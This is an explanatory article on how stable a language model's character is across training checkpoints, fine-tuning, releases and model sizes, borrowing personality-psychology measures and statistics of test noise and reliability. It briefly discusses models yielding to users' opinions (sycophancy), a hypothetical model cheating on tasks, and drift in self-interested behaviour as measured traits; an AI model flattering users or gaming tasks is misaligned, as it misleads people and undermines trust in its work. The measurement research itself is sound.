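# How stable a language model's character is across training checkpoints, fine-tuning, releases and model size

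## What it means for a model's character to be stable

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a short piece of text. Two models will often behave differently on the same request. For example, one may give way as soon as the user objects while the other keeps its position, or one may refuse anything that looks risky while the other answers. A tendency that shows across many situations is called a disposition, or trait. A model's character is all its dispositions taken together, as they appear when nobody has asked it to play a role.

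A model exists in many versions, and its character may differ between them. Its developer saves many copies during training, adjusts it afterwards for particular uses, replaces it with a successor and often publishes it in several sizes. Psychologists have measured the stability of human personality since the 1930s. Their work shows that "stable" can refer to several properties, and that a trait can have one without the others.

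### How a model is made

A model's behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training. Many developers publish only the final checkpoint, or none. The Allen Institute for AI published every checkpoint for Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. This makes Olmo 3 a convenient example of the usual order of training stages.

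Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports using up to 5.9 trillion tokens for this stage. Its mid-training stage then uses a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of 100 billion tokens, rich in code, mathematics and question answering. This set includes instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for later stages, so the model starts learning some of an assistant's skills before it is trained to be one. A further stage of 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on model size, teaches it to handle long documents. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives.

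Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference optimization, which includes methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), it trains on pairs of answers, one better and one worse, and becomes more likely to produce answers like the better one. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Post-training takes much less time than training the base model. The Olmo team spent roughly 56 days training its 32-billion-weight reasoning model, about 47 on the base model and 9 on post-training.

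A lineage is the chain of checkpoints that leads from a base model to one finished model. One base can start several lineages. For example, Olmo 3 Base is the starting point for a "Think" model that reasons at length before answering, an "Instruct" model that answers directly, and "RL-Zero" models trained with reinforcement learning without SFT or DPO first. A release is a finished model published under a name, and a family is a developer's series of releases.

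Studies vary widely in how many checkpoints they measure per lineage. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation between models, uses 21 checkpoints, with one base, one SFT and one further-trained checkpoint from each of seven lineages. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) uses 741 checkpoints, 504 of them from pretraining, across 30 lineages. Three checkpoints per lineage can show that a finished model differs from its base, but not when in pretraining a habit first appeared.

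### What counts as a disposition

Personality psychologists define traits as relatively enduring, automatic patterns of thought, feeling and behaviour that are fairly consistent across situations. Of these, behaviour is what researchers can measure in a model, and they express a disposition as a score or rate over many prompts. In a typical example, Huang and Cai measure deference by presenting 240 short moral accounts, having the user state an opinion on each, and recording how far the probability of the model's verdict moves toward the user's side. A shift on one account could come from its wording, so the average over all 240 is better evidence of a trait.

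A model's style can be mistaken for its character. In *This Is So Claude!*, a philosophical essay on how users recognise Anthropic's model Claude, Loi (2026) distinguishes verbal tics from what he calls projectible character, an organisation of tendencies that lets an observer predict how the model will respond to unfamiliar tasks. In his example, a model may repeat the phrase "load-bearing", or it may habitually look for the point on which an argument rests, and it could keep that habit after it stops using the phrase. Loi presents no data and acknowledges that blind tests might show the supposed character to be only a stereotype. His distinction still matters for measurement, because a new release that stops using its predecessor's characteristic phrases may not have changed in any other way.

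Psychologists once disputed whether people have traits at all. Dispositionists held that fairly constant traits guide behaviour, while situationists held that circumstances mostly do. The statistics used to measure stability matter to that dispute, and they apply to models with little change.

### Four kinds of consistency

In *Are Some People More Consistent?*, Wright and Jackson (2022) sort personality change into a two-by-two table. The change can be in a population or an individual, and it can be absolute or relative to something else, such as other people or the person's other traits. Three commonly used measures come from this table, and a fourth concerns the relations between traits.

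Rank-order consistency is the degree to which individuals keep their places relative to one another on a single trait. Let xᵢ be the score of model i at the first measurement and yᵢ its score at the second, with x̄ and ȳ the averages over all the models. The usual index is the correlation

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

If the correlation r between the models' first and second scores is 1, every model has kept its place in the ranking, and if r is 0, the first score doesn't help predict the second. Some researchers convert the scores to ranks before computing r.

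Mean-level change is the rise or fall of the average, usually in units of the spread at the start:

d = (ȳ − x̄) / SDₓ

where SDₓ is the standard deviation of the first scores. The two indices are independent of each other. The correlation subtracts each occasion's average before it compares anything, so adding the same amount to every score leaves r untouched while d grows. The reverse also happens. *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (2023) gives the case of a population in which benevolence becomes more important to half the people and less important to the other half. The mean does not move, although nearly everyone has changed, and only the rank-order correlation registers it.

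Ipsative consistency is the degree to which one individual keeps the same profile of higher and lower traits. Its index, the profile correlation Q, has the same formula as r, but the sum runs over the traits of one model instead of over many models on one trait:

Q = Σ(xₖ − x̄)(yₖ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xₖ − x̄)² · Σ(yₖ − ȳ)²]

Here xₖ and yₖ are the model's two scores on trait k, and the averages are over that model's own traits. Q measures only the shape of the profile. Wright and Jackson list companion indices that also measure elevation (the average of all the traits) and scatter (how far apart they lie). The same idea applies to individual test questions. Huang and Cai distinguish how much a model yields to users on average across all questions from the item map, which records how much it yields on each one. They found that a model can yield a great deal while the questions on which it yields the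 most differ from checkpoint to checkpoint.

Structural consistency is the degree to which traits correlate with each other in the same way on both occasions. For example, if cautious models also tend to be wordy after SFT, researchers can check whether the two traits still go together when training ends. They do this by computing the correlations between traits across many models at each point and comparing the two sets.

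*Stick to your Role!* (2024) applied rank-order and ipsative consistency to language models. Psychology compares two dates, but this paper compares five contexts, which are simulated conversations on different topics. It computes the correlation for every pair of contexts and averages the results. This tests whether a model's expressed values stay consistent when the subject changes. A model could pass both before and after another month of training, even if its values had changed in between.

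### A worked example

For example, four lineages might score 2.0, 2.5, 3.0 and 3.5 on a 1-to-5 scale of caution after SFT, and 3.0, 3.5, 4.0 and 4.5 as finished models. Every score rises by one point, so the lineages keep their order and the correlation between the two sets of scores is r = 1. The average rises from 2.75 to 3.75. Dividing that change by the standard deviation of the first scores, about 0.645, gives an effect size of d ≈ 1.55.

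Now take the first lineage alone and look at four of its traits:

| | Caution | Verbosity | Deference | Boldness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 2.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Finished model | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 |

In the first lineage, verbosity went from the strongest trait to the weakest, and boldness rose from third to first. The correlation between its old and new trait profiles is about −0.53, or −0.40 using ranks instead of scores. A user would find that a wordy assistant had become terse and bold, even though the ranking of the four lineages on caution had not changed.

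The example also shows a weakness of the profile correlation, Q. When a profile covers only a handful of traits, Q depends on which pole of each trait the researchers chose to name. Suppose they had measured recklessness instead of caution, reversing the scale so that 2.0 becomes 4.0 and 3.0 stays 3.0. The model's behaviour is the same, r is still 1 and d changes only its sign, but Q drops from −0.53 to −0.95. Profiles over many test items that all run in the same direction avoid this problem, which is a reason to prefer them for models, since testing a model on many items takes little effort.

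### How stable people are

*Sixteen Going on Sixty-Six* (Damian, Spengler and colleagues, 2018) is the longest human comparison with the same kind of measure at both ends. American high-school students filled in a personality inventory in 1960, and 1,795 of them completed a shortened version fifty years later. Across ten traits, the average rank-order correlation was .23, ranging from .09 for impulsiveness to .34 for culture (a taste for art and refinement). Correcting for noise in the test raised the average to .31. The average mean-level change, ignoring direction, was d = .63. Vigour did not change, while "mature personality", roughly a sense of responsibility, rose by 1.64. Caution in the four imaginary lineages changed by 1.55, almost as much as mature personality, the trait that changed most over the fifty years.

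The profile correlations averaged .37, but much of that reflects how similar people are to one another. Profiles paired at random, one person's at sixteen with a stranger's at sixty-six, correlated at .25, because most people resemble the average person and the average profile changes slowly. When Damian and colleagues subtracted the average from each profile and correlated what remained, the figure fell to .17, against .01 for random pairs. Similarity probably inflates the correlations even more for assistant models, since developers train most of them toward similar ideals of helpfulness and politeness. A high profile correlation between two releases is weak evidence of stability until someone has compared it with the correlation between releases from rival companies.

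The correlations between traits also provide rare evidence of whether the structure of personality is stable. Calmness and tidiness were about as closely correlated at age sixty-six (.48) as at sixteen (.50). But self-confidence's correlation with calmness fell from .44 to .14, and its correlation with mature personality fell from .39 to .05. The shortened questionnaire may account for part of that decline, but the result illustrates how one trait can become less correlated with others while the rest of the structure holds.

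People's rank order on personality traits is much more stable over shorter spans, and more stable in adults than in children. *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age* (Roberts and DelVecchio, 2000) combined 3,217 correlations from 152 longitudinal studies. With the interval held at 6.7 years, consistency rose from .31 in childhood to .54 in the college years and .64 at age thirty, then levelled off near .74 between fifty and seventy. A newer meta-analysis, *Personality Stability and Change* (2022), used studies published since 2005, with 178,503 people in its rank-order analysis, and found little rise after twenty-five.

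The time between measurements matters as much as age. According to the psychology blog Replication Index, Roberts and DelVecchio's estimates of stability fall from .55 over one year to .49 over ten and .25 over forty. The blog's correction for noise raises these to .98, .82 and .45. A stability coefficient for a person or a model is therefore close to meaningless unless the interval is given.

The first half of the worked example also appears in human data. *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?* followed a cohort over six years of medical school. Agreeableness had a rank-order correlation of .50, while its average rose by .72 standard deviations. Openness had a correlation of .62, and its average barely changed. Mean-level change is also larger than most people suppose. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026)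 asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change over a lifetime, and estimated the actual changes from eight panel studies with 166,971 participants. The respondents ranked the five broad personality traits among the characteristics that change least. In the panels, those traits changed about as much as life satisfaction, income or self-esteem, and often more.

These numbers help in judging how large a coefficient is, but they are not targets for models, because nothing fixes how many tokens of training correspond to a year of life. If one counted by days, more than four-fifths of Olmo 3's development would come before its training as an assistant properly began. The shape of the human curve is still a useful comparison. Wright and Jackson report that human rank-order correlations fall as the interval grows and then flatten out at about .25, which suggests that something stays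 constant beneath the change. A similar plateau in the correlations between increasingly distant checkpoints would mean that some of a model's early character had lasted, whereas a fall to zero would mean that none had.

### What counts as the same individual

Every formula above pairs a first score with a second score of the same individual. It is obvious what counts as the same individual for people, but this is disputed for models, mostly among philosophers who want to know where a mind would be if a model had one. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, review the candidates: the model itself, a piece of hardware running it, the model as it runs through one conversation, or the conversation as a whole, even if the system switches models halfway. They add candidates of their own based on personas, the characters a model can take on.

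None of these was made for questions about training. On the strictest reading of the first, a model is an abstract function defined by its architecture and weights, so it cannot change over time. Each training step would then create a new individual, and it would make no sense to ask whether the old one had stayed the same. The philosopher David Chalmers counts the function's inability to change among his reasons for rejecting it as the individual. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) includes this view, under the name "Weights", among five ways to interpret a model's "I". It also describes a "Family" self, which includes all the checkpoints, fine-tuned versions and successors in a series.

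Loi's essay distinguishes a character from its bearer. The same recognisable character can occur in different bearers, as when another model reproduces Claude's manner, and a single bearer can persist while its character changes. Continuity of character can therefore be measured whatever one decides about the bearer. This requires only a sensible rule for pairing scores, which depends on the comparison being made.

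| Comparison | Nearest human case | Rank-order consistency | Mean-level change | Ipsative consistency | Structural consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints of one run | One person at several ages | Only with several lineages at matching stages | Yes; for one lineage, its own rise or fall | Yes, within a single lineage | Only with many lineages |
| Successive releases | Generations of one family | Only with several developers' families | Yes, from one generation to the next | Yes, within one family | Only with many families |
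| Model sizes | Siblings | Only with several families in matching sizes | A difference between sizes, not a change | Yes, as likeness between siblings | Only with many families |

Checkpoints are the closest match to the human case, because each one starts from the weights of the one before. There are exceptions. For the larger Olmo 3 model, the team ran mid-training twice in parallel and merged the results, so later checkpoints descend from both runs. A single lineage is enough to track a trait's level or a profile, but rank-order consistency can only be measured across several lineages, and few are available. With the seven lineages in *Coopshift*, a correlation must exceed about .75 to be significant at the usual 5 percent level, compared with about .36 for the thirty in Huang and Cai.

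Releases are more loosely related to each other than checkpoints or fine-tuned versions are. The Olmo team made Olmo 3.1 Think by running reinforcement learning for longer on the Olmo 3 recipe, whereas for Olmo 3 it had built new datasets at every stage. Readers can't tell from a version number which kind of change a developer made. If a developer starts again from a new base model, any resemblance must come from shared data, methods or ideas of what the assistant should be like. The individual in the formula is then the developer's family of models, and rank-order consistency measures whether, for example, one company's models remain more cautious than another's across generations.

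Models of different sizes share even less that could carry a character from one to another. The 7-billion and 32-billion versions of Olmo 3 were trained on similar data, but they share no weights and neither was derived from the other. Comparing them tests whether a training recipe produces similar characters at different scales. Huang and Cai use "sibling" in another sense, for models trained along different routes from the same base. Those models are more closely related, since they share all of their pretraining.

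Comparing different individuals can also misjudge how much one individual changes. When Damian and colleagues followed the same people for fifty years, the average change was .63 standard deviations. In a second sample, they compared people in their twenties with people in their sixties and found an average difference of about .25. Part of the gap must come from the later starting age in the second sample, but inferring how a model develops from a series of finished models could misjudge the change in the same way.

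The way character is measured also has to stay the same. Damian and colleagues discuss an earlier study that found no significant rank-order stability over 63 years. Teachers rated the participants at age 14, but at 77 the participants rated themselves and were also rated by people close to them, so the change of raters may have hidden any stability. Comparing a base model with a finished assistant poses a similar problem, because the base model has never learned the special format in which the assistant receives messages. Huang and Cai therefore mark the turns of every conversation with plain "User" and "Assistant" labels that a base model can read. They also write the assistant's first answer themselves and flag checkpoints that fail a simple comprehension test.

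In one respect, character stability is easier to study in models than in people, because a researcher can copy a checkpoint, train the copies differently and compare them with the unchanged original.

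## Telling a change in character from noise in the test

A checkpoint and an altered copy of it can get different test scores even when their dispositions are the same. This is because a test uses only a sample of the possible prompts, and most models answer the same prompt differently from one attempt to the next. This noise can also make the models in a stable group appear to have changed order.

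### Sampling error in a rate

Suppose a researcher gives two versions of a model 60 tasks each. The older version cheats in 50% of its episodes and the newer one in 65%. Each rate has a standard error, which is roughly how far a measured rate typically falls from the rate that unlimited testing would give. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for a rate p measured on n independent tasks:

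SE = √[p(1 − p) / n]

The standard error is about 6.5 points for the older version and 6.2 for the newer. If the two versions worked on different tasks, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 9 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the 15-point difference, from about −2.5 to 32.5 points, so the newer version may cheat much more than the older one or no more at all.

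Giving both versions the same 60 tasks usually helps, because some tasks tempt every model more than others. Suppose both versions cheat on 27 tasks, neither cheats on 18, only the older cheats on 3 and only the newer on 12. The rates are still 50% and 65%. The researcher now scores each task as +1, 0 or −1, according to which version cheated, and computes the standard error of those 60 differences. It is about 6.2 points, so the interval runs from about 3 to 27 and excludes zero. The gain depends on the correlation r between the two versions' results across tasks:

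SE² = SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r · SE₁ · SE₂

Here r is about .52. If it were zero, using the same tasks would gain nothing.

A test can also be too small to detect a real change. At the usual 5% significance level, a change must be at least 2.8 standard errors for a test to detect it four times out of five. In the example, that is 25 points with different tasks and 17 with the same tasks. Detecting a 5-point change would take roughly 730 shared tasks. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports this limit for a test of self-interested behaviour made of 30 questions, each in six wordings. The test could detect a change of about 3 points in a model that gave the desired answer 95% of the time. For models that gave it 85% or 63% of the time, the limit was 6.5 to 11 points, because the variance of each answer, p(1 − p), grows as the rate p approaches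 50%. A finding of "no change" therefore means little unless the researcher states how large a change the test could have missed.

A model that answers one of the six wordings badly will probably answer the others badly too, so Kaplan treats the question, not the wording, as the unit when calculating error. Ignoring such groups can greatly understate the error. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one that treated every question as independent.

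Asking each question several times reduces the error caused by randomness in the model's answers. In one of Miller's examples, a test of 198 questions can detect differences as small as 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten. The rest of the error comes from the choice of questions, and only adding more questions will reduce it. Miller advises against removing the randomness by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how varied its answers are. At a temperature of zero, a model that would cheat on a task 60% of the time may cheat every time, so the researcher is no longer measuring the same behaviour.

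Testing many traits also raises the risk of a false alarm. If a researcher tests ten independent traits at the 5% level and none has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, corrects for this across every comparison, including those a user might not want to report.

### How an unreliable test hides stability

Noise has a different effect on rank-order consistency. It adds uncertainty to the correlation between two sets of scores, but it also pulls the correlation toward zero. The size of this effect depends on the test's reliability, which in its simplest form is

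reliability = variance between models / (variance between models + error variance)

Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) point out in *The reliability paradox* that a test's reliability can be low either because the test is noisy or because the individuals differ too little for it to tell them apart. The researchers gave students well-known psychological tasks twice, three weeks apart. Several tasks that produce the same average effect in study after study ranked the students inconsistently across the two sessions, because the students were so alike.

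The second reason matters for assistant models, which developers train toward similar ideals. Suppose the true cheating rates of a group of lineages have a standard deviation of 10 points after SFT, and the test has a standard error of 6 points. The test's reliability is 100 / (100 + 36), or .74. If the rest of post-training reduces the standard deviation between lineages to 4 points, the same test has a reliability of only 16 / (16 + 36), or .31.

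In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman showed how reliability limits a correlation:

observed r = true r × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

Even if every lineage in the example kept its exact place, so that the true correlation was 1, the observed correlation would be only about √(.74 × .31), or .48. A reader could easily mistake that for a major reshuffling. With four times as many tasks, the standard error would fall to 3 points and this correlation would rise to about .77.

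Spearman's correction reverses the formula by dividing the observed correlation by the ceiling. In the example, an observed .30 becomes .30 / .48, or about .63. The correction is useful as a rough guide, but it is unstable when reliability is low. Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023), in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, simulated typical experiments in which the true correlation was .80. The corrected values ran from .38 to 1.72, and about a tenth of them were above 1, which is impossible for a correlation. They also show that adding more people makes the estimate more precise, but only more trials per person bring it closer to the true correlation. Similarly, a study of a hundred lineages with a few tasks each would give a precise estimate that was much too low.

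The correction also depends on which kind of reliability the researcher uses. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) distinguishes test–retest reliability, the stability of scores when the same test is repeated, from parallel-forms reliability, the agreement between differently worded versions of it. A model may answer one wording in the same odd way every time. Test–retest reliability counts that oddity as part of the trait, while parallel-forms reliability counts it as error. Parallel forms are the better basis for a claim about a disposition, because a disposition should show across many situations.

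### Profiles that all assistants share

Rank-order correlations are often too low, but profile correlations are often too high. Suppose two unrelated assistants complete a questionnaire on the Big Five, the five broad traits that most personality tests measure:

| | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Openness | Extraversion | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
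| Assistant B | 4.3 | 4.5 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| Group norm | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 1.9 |

The two assistants' profiles correlate at .99 only because both assistants, like the rest of the group, describe themselves as agreeable, conscientious and calm. If they were two releases of one model, the same correlation would look like proof that its character had barely changed.

Subtracting the group's average on each trait removes this shared part, and Damian and colleagues did this with their students' profiles. Assistant A's profile becomes (0.1, 0.1, 0, −0.2, −0.1), and B's becomes (−0.1, 0.2, −0.1, 0, 0). Their correlation is about .16. If mₖ and nₖ are the group's averages on trait k at the first and second measurements, the corrected index is the ordinary profile correlation Q computed on xₖ − mₖ and yₖ − nₖ.

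Wright and Jackson found the same effect in four large panels of people who answered the same personality items several times. A person's first two profiles correlated at .59 to .69 before the correction and .44 to .51 after it. The profiles of randomly paired strangers correlated at .27 to .40 before the correction, far below the .99 for the two assistants in the example.

The corrected correlation is very sensitive to small errors, because the differences left after subtracting the norm are small. If assistant B scored 3.3 on extraversion instead of 3.4, the corrected correlation would rise from .16 to .41, while the raw one would stay at .99. Five traits are too few for this calculation, and a profile over a hundred or more test items is much more reliable.

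The norm also needs to come from a suitable group. *Trait emotion regulation similarity and well-being*, a study of couples, uses separate norms for men and women because their average profiles may differ. Base models and finished assistants probably need separate norms for the same reason. The group must also be large. If the norm is the average of only the two assistants being compared, their corrected profiles are mirror images and correlate at exactly −1. Because each measurement has its own norm, the corrected index ignores any change that all the models share. If every developer's assistant became more cautious by the same amount, only a measure of mean-level change would detect it.

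Huang and Cai deal with a similar problem in their item maps. Two checkpoints may seem to yield to the user on the same questions only because both tend to change their answers on those questions anyway. Huang and Cai therefore record how each checkpoint answers when the user applies no pressure. They use those answers to predict the finished model's item map, and count only the improvement in prediction that comes from adding the checkpoint's own map.

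### How many lineages a ranking needs

Adding test questions can't make up for having too few lineages. Four lineages can be ranked in 24 ways. If their rankings after SFT and at the end of training were unrelated, the two would still match perfectly one time in 24, and would either match or be exactly reversed one time in 12. A perfect match between four lineages therefore fails the usual two-sided 5% test. With five lineages, a perfect match passes, but the result fails if two neighbours swap places, even though the rank correlation is still .90.

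Confidence intervals show the same thing. The following are approximate 95% intervals for the ordinary correlation:

| Lineages | Observed correlation | Range of plausible true values |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | .90 | −.45 to 1.00 |
| 5 | .90 | .09 to .99 |
| 7 | .70 | −.11 to .95 |
| 30 | .70 | .45 to .85 |

A study of five lineages can at best show that their order was not completely scrambled, and it cannot distinguish weak stability from almost perfect stability. Studies of people have the same problem even with larger groups. *Evidence for absence of links between striatal dopamine synthesis capacity and working memory capacity, spontaneous eye-blink rate, and trait impulsivity* repeatedly drew random subsets from its own brain-imaging data. With 15 people per subset, the 95% interval for one correlation ran from −.42 to .62. According to *Attachment Manifestations in Daily Interpersonal Interactions*,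 correlations of the size usual in research on individual differences begin to settle only at about 250 people.

No study of training checkpoints comes near that number, and lineages are often less independent than people are. Huang and Cai's 30 lineages belong to 10 model families, and some start from the same base. Lineages may keep similar ranks because they share a base, so 30 related lineages carry less information than 30 unrelated ones. Strong correlations from small studies need particular caution. In a small sample only a very large correlation can reach significance, so the published correlations tend to be ones that chance has inflated.

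A researcher with only a few lineages can still measure how far each one has moved, because the precision of that measurement depends on the number of tasks.

### When the test itself changes

In the cases so far, the test has been noisy but has measured the same thing each time. This may not hold during training. An early checkpoint may not be able to interpret the question, so scores can change at later checkpoints as the model's comprehension improves.

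Psychologists call the property at stake measurement invariance. A test has it if individuals with the same level of the trait give the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, who argue against giving human tests to AI systems without new validation, explain it with a standard model of an answer to item i:

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

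Here ξ is the true level of the trait and εᵢ is random noise. The loading λᵢ is how strongly the trait affects the answer, and the intercept αᵢ is the part of the answer that does not depend on the trait. Comparing two groups is safe when α and λ are the same in both.

Suppose a finished assistant answers a question about caution on a 1-to-5 scale with α = 0 and λ = 1, so that a true caution of 4 gives an average answer of 4. An early checkpoint that does not understand the question picks among the five options at random. Its average answer is 3 however cautious it is, so α = 3 and λ = 0. The average rises from 3 to 4 over training, and a researcher could report that the model became more cautious when it had only learned to understand the question.

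The two kinds of failure affect different measures of stability. If the intercept shifts by the same amount in every lineage, the measured mean-level change is wrong but the rank-order correlation is unaffected. If the early loadings are zero, the early ranking is pure noise and cannot predict the later one. That result would look like evidence that character forms late in training, but the test could not have detected character at the earlier stage.

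Testing properly for invariance requires estimating α and λ from many models at each stage, which few studies can do. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, notes that some survey researchers reject strict invariance as too demanding, and that the human values index it uses fails the requirement across countries. This is a fair objection to requiring perfect equivalence, but a comparison is still invalid if one of the models cannot follow the question.

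A comprehension check, such as Huang and Cai's set of questions with known answers, catches the worst cases. A checkpoint that passes can handle easy questions but may still misread a subtle one. Huang and Cai also measure how often a model abandons its verdict after a neutral remark from the user. At the end of the first pretraining stage, the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model did so in 46% of cases. Counting every changed answer would treat these cases as giving way to the user, so the researchers subtract the neutral rate from the rate under pressure.

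Finished assistants can also make the comparison invalid by declining to answer. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites refusal rates near 30% when major models take standard human questionnaires. If the base model answers every item and the assistant skips a third, their averages cover different questions.

The prompt's format is harder to hold constant, because finished assistants are trained to use their own message format, called a chat template, which base models have not learned. Small changes in format can have large effects. Lin cites accuracy differences of up to 76 percentage points between formats of the same task, and a case in which relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of a model's moral preferences.

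Huang and Cai's plain labels avoid a change of format, but people don't normally use a finished assistant that way. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) argues for testing every chat-trained model in its own template, because not doing so introduces an error for some training recipes and not others. An uneven error is worse than a constant one because it can change the ranking of lineages as well as their average.

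It is safest to test the finished model both with plain labels and in its own template. Suppose a base model gives way to the user in 30% of cases with plain labels, and the finished assistant does so in 45% with plain labels and 60% in its own template. A researcher who compared the base model with the templated assistant would report a rise of 30 percentage points. Only 15 of those points separate the two models when both are tested with plain labels. The other 15 come from switching the assistant to its template, so they cannot count as a change that training made to the model's behaviour under the original test.

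## Giving the same model the same questionnaire again

Repeating a questionnaire on a model whose weights have not changed shows how much its scores vary without any training. A difference between two checkpoints is evidence of a change in character only if it is larger than this variation. The amount of variation depends on whether the researcher only resamples the answers or also changes the wording, the conversation before the question, or the role that the prompt assigns.

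### Repeating an identical prompt

A model gives every possible next token a score. The software running it turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of that token is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

As T approaches 0, the highest-scoring token takes all the probability, however narrow its lead.

Suppose one checkpoint answers a question about caution with 3, 4 or 5, with probabilities of 35%, 40% and 25%, and the next checkpoint's probabilities are 40%, 35% and 25%. At temperature 1, their average answers are 3.90 and 3.85. At temperature 0, the first checkpoint always answers 4 and the second always answers 3. Both sets of answers are perfectly repeatable, but the test shows caution falling by a full point when the real difference is 0.05 points. Lin adds that the most reliable setting may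 be the least representative of how people normally use the model.

A model may answer the same questionnaire differently even at temperature 0. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) lists rounding errors and unannounced updates by the provider as reasons to retest even at this setting. After an update, the researcher is no longer testing the same weights.

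People usually retake a personality test weeks later, and changes in mood or circumstances can alter their answers. Lin cites test–retest reliabilities of .76 to .84 over eight weeks for one well-validated Big Five questionnaire. A model goes through no such interval between fresh conversations, so *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) avoids the term "test–retest reliability" for its own repeated runs, which isolate the randomness in generating an answer.

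That randomness varies a lot between models. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) had each of 31 models simulate the same 30 survey respondents 20 times. It reports the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between respondents rather than between runs. The median was .87, with a range from .52 for DeepSeek 3.2 to .93 for several models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The paper compares these with a human figure of .78.

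Single answers are much less repeatable than averages. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), 50 models answered three questions twice, in identical prompts. They gave the same answer in 70.5% of cases, and the two sets of answers correlated at only .55. Another 35 questions appeared in more than one questionnaire, and the models' average scores on those questions correlated at .915 between the two appearances.

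### The same questions after an unrelated conversation

Kovač and colleagues first tested the effect of irrelevant context in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*. They asked a 2023 version of ChatGPT about its values after short conversations on unrelated topics, after Wikipedia paragraphs about music genres, and with the questions formatted as computer code. Conversation topic and question format each significantly shifted all ten personal values. For example, presenting the questions as C++ code lowered benevolence. Even the paragraphs about music shifted every value except power.

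Their 2024 paper, *Stick to your Role!*, measured this instability in 21 models from the LLaMa-2, Mistral, Mixtral, Phi, Qwen and GPT-3.5 families. A second copy of the model plays a human user and opens with a message about grammar, a joke, a poem, history or chess. The two copies exchange three messages, and then the "user" presents one item from a 40-item questionnaire on ten basic values, such as tradition and power. Each item gets its own copy of the conversation, so earlier answers can't influence later ones.

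The paper's rank-order figures compare characters played by the same model, not one model with another. Kovač and colleagues told each model to play 60 characters from Tolkien's fiction and, separately, 50 real people. They checked whether the characters still ranked in the same order on each value when the topic changed. The profile figures come from models with no assigned role, so they are closer to measuring default character. The table gives the results for four of the more stable models, with two studies of people for comparison.

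| | Rank order of Tolkien characters, or of people | Value profile, no assigned role |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | .43 | .84 |
| The same model, compressed to 4 bits | .30 | .82 |
| Qwen-72B | .24 | .73 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | .28 | .48 |
| People from age 10 to 12 | .57 | .66 |
| People from age 20 to 28 | .66 | .59 |

The comparison favours the models, because changing the subject of a conversation should matter far less than eight years in a person's twenties. All 21 models still had lower rank-order stability than the humans, including when they played real people, where the best result was .50. Because the comparison is so favourable, the high profile correlations can't show that a model is as stable as a person. Low ones are more informative, such as the base model LLaMa-2-70b's profile correlation of only .17 between topics, compared with .47 for its chat version.

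Every fine-tuned model in the comparison had a more stable profile than its base model. In studies of training, scores are therefore noisier at the start of a model's post-training than at the end, and a base checkpoint needs testing in more contexts than a finished assistant to give an equally precise score.

The instability also appeared outside the questionnaire. The best model's rank-order correlation between topics was .31 for how many coins the characters chose to give to beggars, .16 for returning a lost bag, and .68 for how much time simulated real people set aside for religion.

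None of the models in the 2024 paper is current. The same group, the Flowers Team, has later results in its *Stick To Your Role! Leaderboard*, which includes 2025 models such as Qwen3 and Llama 4. The team made the test harder by giving each character a different topic and using contexts of up to 6,000 tokens. Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, the most stable model in the 2024 paper, scores .28 on this version. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct all score about .81, so the finding that models cannot match the human rank-order figures no longer holds. Some newer models still do badly; phi-4 scores .10. The leaderboard doesn't measure profiles without an assigned role.

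A model can also play the same role differently in different kinds of writing. In *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025) gave five models roles and compared their survey answers, essays, social media posts and chats. Their inconsistency score runs from 0, when the same trait always appears, to 1, when the traits appear at random. Llama-3.3 70B scored .07 for happy or sad roles, .27 for personality types and .40 for political positions. Antagonistic and careless characters were among the hardest to sustain, which the researchers attribute to a bias toward socially desirable answers.

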